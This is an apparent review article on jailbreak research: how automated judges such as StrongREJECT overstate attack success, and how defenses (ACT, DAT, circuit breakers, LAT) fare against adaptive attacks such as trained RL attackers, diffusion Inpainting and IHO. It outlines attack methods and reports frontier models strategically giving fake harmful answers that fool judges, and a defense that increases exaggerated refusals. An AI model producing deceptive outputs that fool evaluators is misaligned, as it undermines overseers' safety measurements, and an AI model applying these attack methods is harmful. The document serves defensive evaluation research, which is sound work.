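StrongREJECT rewards convincing answers, so it can reward answers that are wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes how some leading models produce such answers. Even when they could refuse a harmful request, they respond with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors or is otherwise useless in practice.

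Models vary unpredictably in how readily they do this, even within the same family, and the researchers found no clear cause. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The fakes fooled every judge in the study that looked only at the output. According to a summary of *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* on the website Papernotes, the team produced the fakes for this test by telling models to write flawed answers. The test therefore shows that these judges can't recognize a good fake, but it doesn't measure how many published jailbreaks were fakes.

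Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the fakes with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They checked the probes on tasks with verifiable answers. They also steered the model along the direction a probe had learned, which tests whether that direction affects the behavior or only accompanies it. Probes require access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can't use them on most commercial models.

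A fake answer can mislead an automated attack as well as the researcher. An attack that uses a judge to decide which prompts to keep may settle on one that produces convincing nonsense. *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a defense by training a model to give useless answers rather than useful harmful ones if its refusals fail. Developers can combine this defense with circuit breakers.

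In one example, the model answered a request for help with hate mail with a list of absurd steps. StrongREJECT, HarmBench's judge and two others classified the answer as harmful, but a human did not. On Qwen3-8B, the added training lowered the measured attack success rate only slightly, but human raters found the remaining answers less usable and often nonsensical. An ordinary judge would therefore overstate the attack's success and miss much of the defense's benefit.

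### The March 2026 audit

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary refusals and ordinary harmful answers. Attacks can distort a model's writing, models differ in style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges under these conditions:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from HarmBench's test set.
2. Send them to four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen3-32B) in five ways: repeated direct requests, GCG, the REINFORCE version of GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N.
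3. Score the answers with a small version of StrongREJECT and keep only those that score above 0.5.
4. Have people label the kept answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counts as harmful.
5. Compare these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves. Workers hired through Labelbox labeled another 4,272 after passing a short test. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Incorrect instructions counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so the judges' false positives in this audit are mostly answers in which the model evaded the request rather than failed attempts to comply.

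Some of the published counts conflict. The two sets of labels add up to 6,642, the total the paper usually gives, but it also mentions 6,442. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The paper also states that the number of answers falls with each level from 1 to 5, so levels 3 to 5, the harmful ones, can contain at most 60% of the answers. The harmful share is therefore almost certainly about 22%.

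For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the large Gemma model's. Three of the four judges had an overall accuracy between 51% and 59%.

A different threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.48 on answers from the REINFORCE attack to 0.64 on answers from GCG.

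Human labelers also didn't rate the answers as more harmful as the attacks continued to optimize. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly break a model's refusal and do little to improve the content that follows. The pattern could also come from how they selected the answers, because the first judge had already removed most refusals, including those from early in an attack.

The errors affected Best-of-N most, because it makes thousands of attempts per request and the judge can wrongly count any of them as a success. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

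### What near-chance accuracy does and doesn't mean

Judges whose accuracy is near 50% may still recognize plain refusals reliably, because the first judge removed nearly all of these easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 960 are obvious refusals, 20 are harmful and 20 only sound harmful. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the other 40 is right about 98% of the time. But it flags about ten harmful answers and ten harmless ones, so about half of its reported successes are false.

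This partly explains why Souly and colleagues found HarmBench's judge fairly accurate in 2024, since their sample contained many harmless answers. But StrongREJECT also had almost no bias in 2024, and in the audit people labeled as harmful only about 22% of the answers it flagged. The audit used newer models and attacks that make far more attempts, so a judge's validation on one set of attacks may not hold for another. The 22% also depends on how many answers the researchers took from each attack, so it isn't a general measure of the judge's precision.

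The audit also cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because no one labeled the answers it rejected. For the other four judges, the audit measures only how often they miss harmful answers that StrongREJECT caught. The researchers chose this design because most attack attempts fail, and labeling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget.

Some evidence suggests that judges can often miss successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites RobustJudge, an evaluation in which optimized text could make judges pass every harmful output as safe. A researcher testing a jailbreak has no reason to attack the judge deliberately, so this result is more relevant to companies that use such models to filter answers in a product.

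None of the audit's four models was robustness-trained. The researchers warn that the gibberish circuit breakers produce might make judging even harder. When Simko and colleagues ran an embedding attack on rerouted Llama-3, HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT disagreed widely over the results. This also suggests that judging is harder for such models, but without human labels it is not clear which judge was wrong.

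### Correcting a reported success rate

The audit corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If an attack has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision is 30%, the corrected rate is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 27\%$.

This correction deals with false positives only. Let $A$ be the reported ASR, $p$ the precision for requests counted as broken, and $m$ the share of the remaining requests on which the judge missed a harmful answer. The true rate is

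$$A\,p + (1-A)\,m.$$

The audit's correction sets $m$ to zero. Here are four invented cases:

| Reported ASR | Precision | Missed among the rest | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| 90% | 30% | 15% | 28.5% |
| 2% | 30% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 30% | 15% | 15.3% |

Missed successes hardly matter when an attack seems to succeed almost always, because few requests are left to count as failures, but they could matter more than anything else when a defense seems almost unbreakable. Although the 15% is probably far too high for a weak attack that produces mostly plain refusals, a developer who reports an ASR of 2% should check some of the 98% of requests counted as failures.

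Even if the judge missed no harmful answers among those stored, the corrected rate of 27% would not be an upper bound on the attack's success rate, because it covers only the answers the attack returned. An attack that stops at the first flagged answer may stop at a false alarm, whereas with a better judge it might have continued and produced a harmful answer within a few more attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. If the judge's precision is 30% and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged answers is truly harmful is

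$$1 - (1-0.3)^5 \approx 83\%.$$

The five answers are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same model, concern the same request and go to the same judge. A judge that wrongly flags one vague answer about a subject as harmful will probably do so again. In the extreme case, all flagged answers are truly harmful for 30% of requests, and none are for the other 70%. The precision is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of five flagged answers is truly harmful is then also 30%, the same as for a single answer. The real figure should lie between 30% and 83%.

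The audit contains direct evidence that judges tend to get the same answers wrong. Their accuracy differed widely between requests, and on some requests all four judges nearly always agreed with one another but not with the human labels. Three judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but their accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. It would not have fallen if the judges' errors were independent. Adding more judges of the same kind is therefore a weak safeguard, and the judges' averaged scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings.

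### How the studies that broke defenses checked their results

The main attacks on robustness-trained models differ greatly in how well they guard against these errors.

| Result | What decided success | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Random search on R2D2 and other models | GPT-4, top score only | The team read all the answers and marked models on which GPT-4 made many mistakes |
| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | HarmBench's judge | The team read a small sample |
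| Conversations by red teamers | Agreement of a red teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o | People approved every success |
| REINFORCE attack on circuit breakers | HarmBench's judge, which also guided the attack | The team published a random sample of successes |
| Trained attacker on circuit breakers | HarmBench's judge, with the probability of a target string guiding the attack | The team reviewed the attacks for any that exploited the scoring |
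| Human prompt injections | A program that checked the agent's actions | The team reviewed the attacks |

The prompt injection results from the October 2025 competition are the best protected against miscounting. The test environment automatically checked whether each attack had tricked the agent into the unwanted action, so nobody had to decide whether a text was harmful. People broke every challenge that used Meta-SecAlign. This is strong evidence that people can break a robustness-trained model, although it concerns injections and not jailbreaks.

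Among the jailbreak results, those from the human conversations collected by Li and colleagues are the best protected against false positives, because people and GPT-4o had to agree on every success. The success rates from these conversations are more likely to be too low than too high.

Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool judges as they do other machine-learning models. Their manual review makes the 100% success rate against circuit breakers more reliable than a figure based only on HarmBench's judge. But they describe the review in less detail than Li and colleagues do, and they did not check for answers of little practical use.

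The 100% success rate of the embedding attack has much weaker support. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) read 20 random answers and found one false positive, on a request for which other answers broke the model. Of 20 answers the judge had labeled harmless, three were harmful. Schwinn and Geisler concluded that their success rate was probably not an overestimate. With samples this small, one error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%, and three in 20 with anything from 3% to 38%. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the figure can't show whether the defense made any difference.

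The main concern with the REINFORCE attack is the judge's double role. If only 30% of the attack's successes were real, its success rate against circuit breakers would fall from 48% to about 14%, still well above GCG's uncorrected 2%. That would still support the conclusion that GCG's objective was too weak, but not the claim that the REINFORCE attack succeeds on about half of the requests.

Language models also scored the two attacks on reasoning models. With the same assumed precision of 30%, the forged-reasoning attack's 94.6% on o1 would become 28%, compared with 0.8% for the plain requests. The puzzle attack's 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet would also become 28%, slightly more than the uncorrected 22% of the best competing attack. Only very large scoring errors would overturn the finding that these attacks work, but moderate errors would be enough to overturn the claim that they work almost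 every time, or to change the order of two attacks with similar rates.

### More reliable measurements

Human checks are affordable if researchers apply them to a sample. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for 1,361 labeled answers, each rated by five people, which is less than $2 per answer. If a team labels 100 randomly chosen flagged answers and finds 30 harmful, the judge's precision is probably between 21% and 39%. A reported ASR of 90% would then become a corrected rate of about 19% to 35%, which is imprecise but far more informative than the original figure. The sample must come from the same attack, model and judge, since the audit found that accuracy changes with each of them.

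A second sample should come from the answers the judge did not flag. Most will be refusals that take seconds to read. This sample matters more than the first for a defense with a low attack success rate. The audit's design did not include it.

Another remedy is to use requests that are easier to judge. The audit team ranked its 100 requests by the judges' average accuracy and kept the top 41 as a new benchmark, ReliableBench. Accuracy on the difficult answers rose to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). The team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on new data.

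Dropping difficult requests also changes what a test covers. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to judge than explicit violence, and a benchmark that omits it would not test defenses against it. The researchers warn that existing tests may already favor the kinds of harm that judges detect easily. They also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges was right, so that developers can work on the difficult cases.

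Tasks with checkable outcomes avoid much of the problem, because a program can verify whether an agent sent a file or a jailbroken model solved an equation. Few harmful requests have outcomes that researchers can safely check, so most jailbreak tests will still need a judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that such tests state what counts as success, validate the judge, give competing attacks the same number of answers and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. The number of answers can matter as much as the judge. On Vicuna, one attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers and DeepInception could generate only one. When both could generate five answers, and the rewriting attack ran one search instead of five, it trailed by 50 points.

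## Defenses tested against attackers trained on them (2026)

After Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses in October 2025, some developers began to train attackers against their own defenses before publishing them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) reports such a test on five open reasoning models. The trained attacker succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests against the original models and on 0% to 30% against models trained with Activation Consistency Training (ACT).

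That attacker had 40 attempts per request. Other teams allowed hundreds or thousands of attempts and broke circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) and the newer method MixAT on most requests. These results revive an old dispute about whether a defense is worth having if it only makes attackers need more attempts.

### What ACT keeps consistent

ACT trains on pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request and a rewrite of it that jailbreaks the original model. The training aims to make the model respond to the rewrite as it would to the plain request, which it usually refuses.

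The two prompts have different wording, so most of their tokens have no counterpart. But both end with the same markers, about six tokens that close the user's message and open the model's turn. At that point the model has read the whole prompt and hasn't yet started to reason, and ACT compares its internal states there. If $h(p)[\ell, t]$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ for the prompt $p$, the loss for one pair is

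$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \big\| h_{\text{new}}(p_{\text{rewrite}})[\ell, t] - h_{\text{original}}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell, t] \big\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of shared markers. If the original model's activation on the plain request were $(1, 0)$ and the new model's activation on the rewrite were $(0.6, 0.8)$, the loss would be $0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$. It reaches zero only when the two are equal. Rerouting leaves the new direction of harmful states open, whereas ACT gives them a destination from which the model already knows how to refuse.

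Shah and colleagues compared ACT with Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which trains the model's output on the rewrite to match the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the plain request. Both methods used the same data, about 100 pairs per model, with rewrites from the PAIR attack. They also used 100 harmless instructions to keep ordinary behavior steady.

### The trained attacker and its results

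For every combination of model and defense, the team trained a new attacker from scratch, starting from the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5:

1. The attacker reads a harmful request and three example jailbreaks, and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers, and StrongREJECT scores the answer from 0 to 1.
3. The attacker sees its earlier prompts, the answers and the scores, and tries again, for up to five rounds. The best score is the reward for the session.
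4. After eight sessions on one request, GRPO updates the attacker.

The attacker trained on 15 requests, three times each, for a total of about 1,800 attempts, and was tested on 85 other HarmBench requests. It again had eight sessions of five rounds per request, and a request counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts scored at least 0.5. The table compares its ASR, in percent, with that of a fixed set of jailbreaks. The trained attacker's rates on the original models also include the 15 training requests.

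| Model | Fixed, original | Fixed, ACT | Fixed, BCT | Trained, original | Trained, ACT | Trained, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 30 | 58 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 6 |

The attacker succeeded on nearly every request against the original models. ACT did at least as well as BCT against this attacker on all five models, although BCT had looked slightly better on two of them under fixed prompts. Even when the attacker succeeded on none of 85 requests, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

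ACT also reduced general ability more than BCT did. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points with ACT and by 0.4 to 2.4 with BCT. The largest drop was for GPT-OSS-20B, from 83.1% to 75.2%. MMLU consists of exam questions, so it would not test whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, as models with circuit breakers had.

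ACT also held up against forged reasoning. The team took jailbreaks that had worked on the original models and replaced the defended model's chain of thought with the original model's compliant one. Models with ACT refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with BCT followed the forged reasoning. In a harder version on Qwen3-8B, the team also wrote the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the model with ACT still refused all 82 requests. ACT seems to settle the decision before the reasoning begins, which would make attacks like H-CoT less effective. However, the team did not optimize the forged reasoning against ACT, so the test gives little evidence of how ACT would perform against an attacker who did.

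### How strong the attacker was

Results on GPT-OSS-20B with ACT suggest that a better attacker would succeed more often. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded 4.5% of the time and the trained attacker only 1%. The difference is about three requests and could be chance. But an attacker with 40 attempts and feedback should beat a fixed set of prompts, so this one had probably not found the best available attack.

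The attacker's examples also came from PAIR, like the rewrites in ACT's training data. R2D2's robustness had not carried over to unfamiliar prompts, so ACT needs testing with attacks that look nothing like PAIR, such as long puzzles and gradual conversations. Unlike Nasr and colleagues' attacker, this one had no description of the defense.

The attacker's training budget was small. Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that longer episodes, which give the attacker more chances to revise its prompt, were one of the main reasons such attackers succeed. Training on the particular request can also matter. Against Phi-4-reasoning with BCT, the attacker broke 6% of new requests but 10 of the 15 it had trained on (67%). The sample is small, but a criminal who wants one particular answer can also practice on that request. ACT did better. The attacker broke none of its training requests on four of the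 models, though it broke 47% of them on Gemma.

In the same paper's prompt injection test, the attacker was a smaller model but trained on about 19,200 attempts, more than ten times as many as the jailbreak attacker. It wrote eight injections for each of 108 new cases, and a program checked whether the answer began with a particular word. Against Qwen3-8B with ACT, it succeeded 59.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for fixed injections from the same benchmark. Its success rate against ACT on the other models ranged from 37% to nearly 100%. Injections differ from jailbreaks, so the larger training budget may not explain the higher success rates, but the result is a reason not to treat the near-zero jailbreak rates as final.

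An attacker with the weights would have further options, which Shah and colleagues did not test as attacks. For example, the attacker could subtract the direction that ACT added to Qwen3-8B's activations. When Shah and colleagues subtracted enough of it in their analysis, the defended model complied with most jailbreaks.

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the model's weights but produces ordinary text. It replaces words in the request with synonyms and keeps a replacement if it moves the model's internal state closer to its average state on harmless prompts. ACT trains for the opposite, so this attack would be a good test of ACT.

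LatentBreak, with up to 30 rounds of replacements, broke R2D2 on 22.0% of 159 HarmBench requests, rerouted Mistral on 23.9% and rerouted Llama-3 on 5.7%, according to HarmBench's judge. In the same study, the random search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues broke R2D2 on only 0.6% of requests, probably because nobody had adapted the attack's prompt to R2D2.

### Attacks with hundreds or thousands of attempts

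Unlike an ordinary language model, which continues a text from left to right, a diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere, so it can also generate a prompt to fit a given answer. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in an attack called Inpainting, which fixes the opening of a harmful answer and has the diffusion model generate many prompts for it. The attack doesn't query the target model while generating the prompts. With 100 prompts per request, it succeeded on 53% of requests against GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

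*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains the diffusion model on the target's text responses and needs nothing else from the target. The diffusion model writes prompts, StrongREJECT scores the target's answers, and direct preference optimization makes prompts like the highest-scoring ones more likely than prompts like the lowest-scoring ones. These steps repeat over several cycles.

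The table compares these attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings of the prompt during training, and MixAT combines these perturbations with attacks made of real text. The second test comes from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). All the tests used requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, and StrongREJECT as the judge, but their thresholds differed. The last two rows cover only the 40 requests that IHO did not train on.

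| Attack and test | Prompts | Score needed | Circuit breakers | LAT | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, Lüdke and colleagues | 2,000 | above 0.5 | 100% | 98% | – | 88% |
| Inpainting, Hu and colleagues | 1,024 | above 0.5 | 92% | 94% | 88% | 77% |
| Inpainting, Limbach and colleagues | 512 | above 0.8 | 25% | 23% | 23% | – |
| IHO, Limbach and colleagues | 512 | above 0.8 | 72% | 45% | 53% | – |

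GCG, the attack most papers use, had succeeded against the same MixAT model on 1% of requests in the first test and 4% in the second, so the model had looked almost unbreakable when tested with GCG alone.

The budget alone can't explain why the rates for Inpainting differ so much. In the test by Limbach and colleagues, the attack broke LAT on about 19% of all 100 requests. If only the number of attempts differed, raising it from 512 to 2,000 could increase this rate to at most $1 - 0.806^{2000/512} \approx 57\%$, well short of 98%. The stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the rest. The diffusion models also differed, and Limbach and colleagues found a bug in the original attack code, which its developers have since fixed.

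IHO's success rate on the original Llama-3 was 80%, so at this budget circuit breakers gave little protection and LAT gave considerably more. Human red teamers in 2024 had found LAT easier to break than circuit breakers, so which defense looks better depends on the attacker.

Because IHO learns from the same judge that scores it, one of the researchers labeled a sample of answers that had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defense had produced them. The labels showed that judges can overstate the ASR by up to 213%, which makes the reported rate about three times the corrected one in the worst case. The correction was largest for circuit breakers, but IHO still clearly outperformed plain Inpainting.

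### Training against the new attack

Hu and colleagues used Inpainting for defense as well. Their Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) trains on 16 diffusion-generated prompts for each harmful request and also perturbs the embeddings, as CAT does. The results on Llama-3-8B show what each part contributes:

| Training | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbations only (CAT) | 0% | 88% | 88% |
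| Diffusion-generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both (DAT) | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Each kind of training protected mainly against one kind of attack, much as Nasr and colleagues had warned. Combining the kinds of training lowered the share of requests that got a harmful answer under at least one attack to 36%, and to 18% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 77% and 75% for MixAT. The five attacks were GCG, Best-of-N with a budget of 1,000 altered requests, Inpainting with 1,024 prompts, PAIR with 20 steps, and 1,000 repetitions of the plain request. An answer counted as harmful if StrongREJECT scored it above 0.5.

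DAT barely changed the models' knowledge scores, but it lowered helpfulness on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated refusals, from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama-3 and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen. Some of the added robustness therefore probably comes from general caution. DAT also had an advantage against the strongest attack tested, because that attack had supplied its training prompts. IHO, which the same research group published four months later, would be a harder test, but the main comparison in the IHO paper does not include DAT.

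No training method in these studies has held up against a strong adaptive attack by an independent team. Outsiders have broken circuit breakers, LAT and MixAT on most requests. The good results for ACT and DAT, and for SecPO against prompt injection, come from the methods' own developers. These results are better evidence than a low attack success rate against fixed prompts, but developers know what their defense was built to stop and may not think of the attack that gets around it.

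### How the success rate depends on attempts

Suppose each attempt on an undefended model has a 5% chance of success, and a defense lowers this to 0.5%. If attempts are independent, the formula used earlier for repeated answers gives these rates:

| Attempts per request | Undefended, $p = 5\%$ | Defended, $p = 0.5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% |

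An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. A developer who allows ten attempts could accurately report that a defense cut the ASR from 40% to 5%, even though the same defense fails on 99% of requests when an attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

A judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts, so the right-hand column would look the same if the defended model never gave a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 200.

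Developers can avoid choosing a single budget by publishing the whole curve, which takes no extra attempts. If $k$ of $m$ attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $n$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{m-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}.$$

A request with three successes in 512 attempts counts as fully broken at that budget. By this formula, an attacker limited to 100 attempts would break it 48% of the time, and one limited to ten about 6%.

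### What a higher cost is worth

In the example, the defense raises the average number of attempts per success from 20 to 200. Jain and colleagues would count that as a real gain. Nasr and colleagues would still call the model insecure if an attacker could break it within a day.

Current attacks are fast enough to strongly support the second view. Limbach and colleagues measured about 1.35 seconds per Inpainting attempt on the circuit-breaker model with one A100 processor. At that speed, 20 attempts take 27 seconds and 200 take four and a half minutes, too small a difference to deter an attacker. A day allows about 64,000 attempts. To limit the attacker to an even chance of success in a day, a defense would have to lower the chance per attempt to about 1 in 92,000.

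This calculation assumes that the attacker runs the model privately. On a hosted model, the vendor can see repeated harmful requests and close the account. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during early experiments, although they had a research grant for this kind of testing. If a vendor usually intervenes after 50 suspicious requests, an attacker would break the undefended model in the example before then 92% of the time, and the defended one 22% of the time. The tenfold increase therefore helps a great deal on a hosted model, but only if the vendor monitors requests.

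The gain shrinks again if attackers can do most of their search on another model. IHO trained on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, succeeded on 92.5% of requests against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind a content filter, with 128 attempts per request. It reached 85.0% after training on GLM itself. Transfer worked less well between models that differed greatly in robustness, so a defense unlike those on downloadable models would make attackers do more of their search where the vendor can see it. But once someone has found a prompt that works reliably, others can reuse it with almost no effort until the vendor blocks it.
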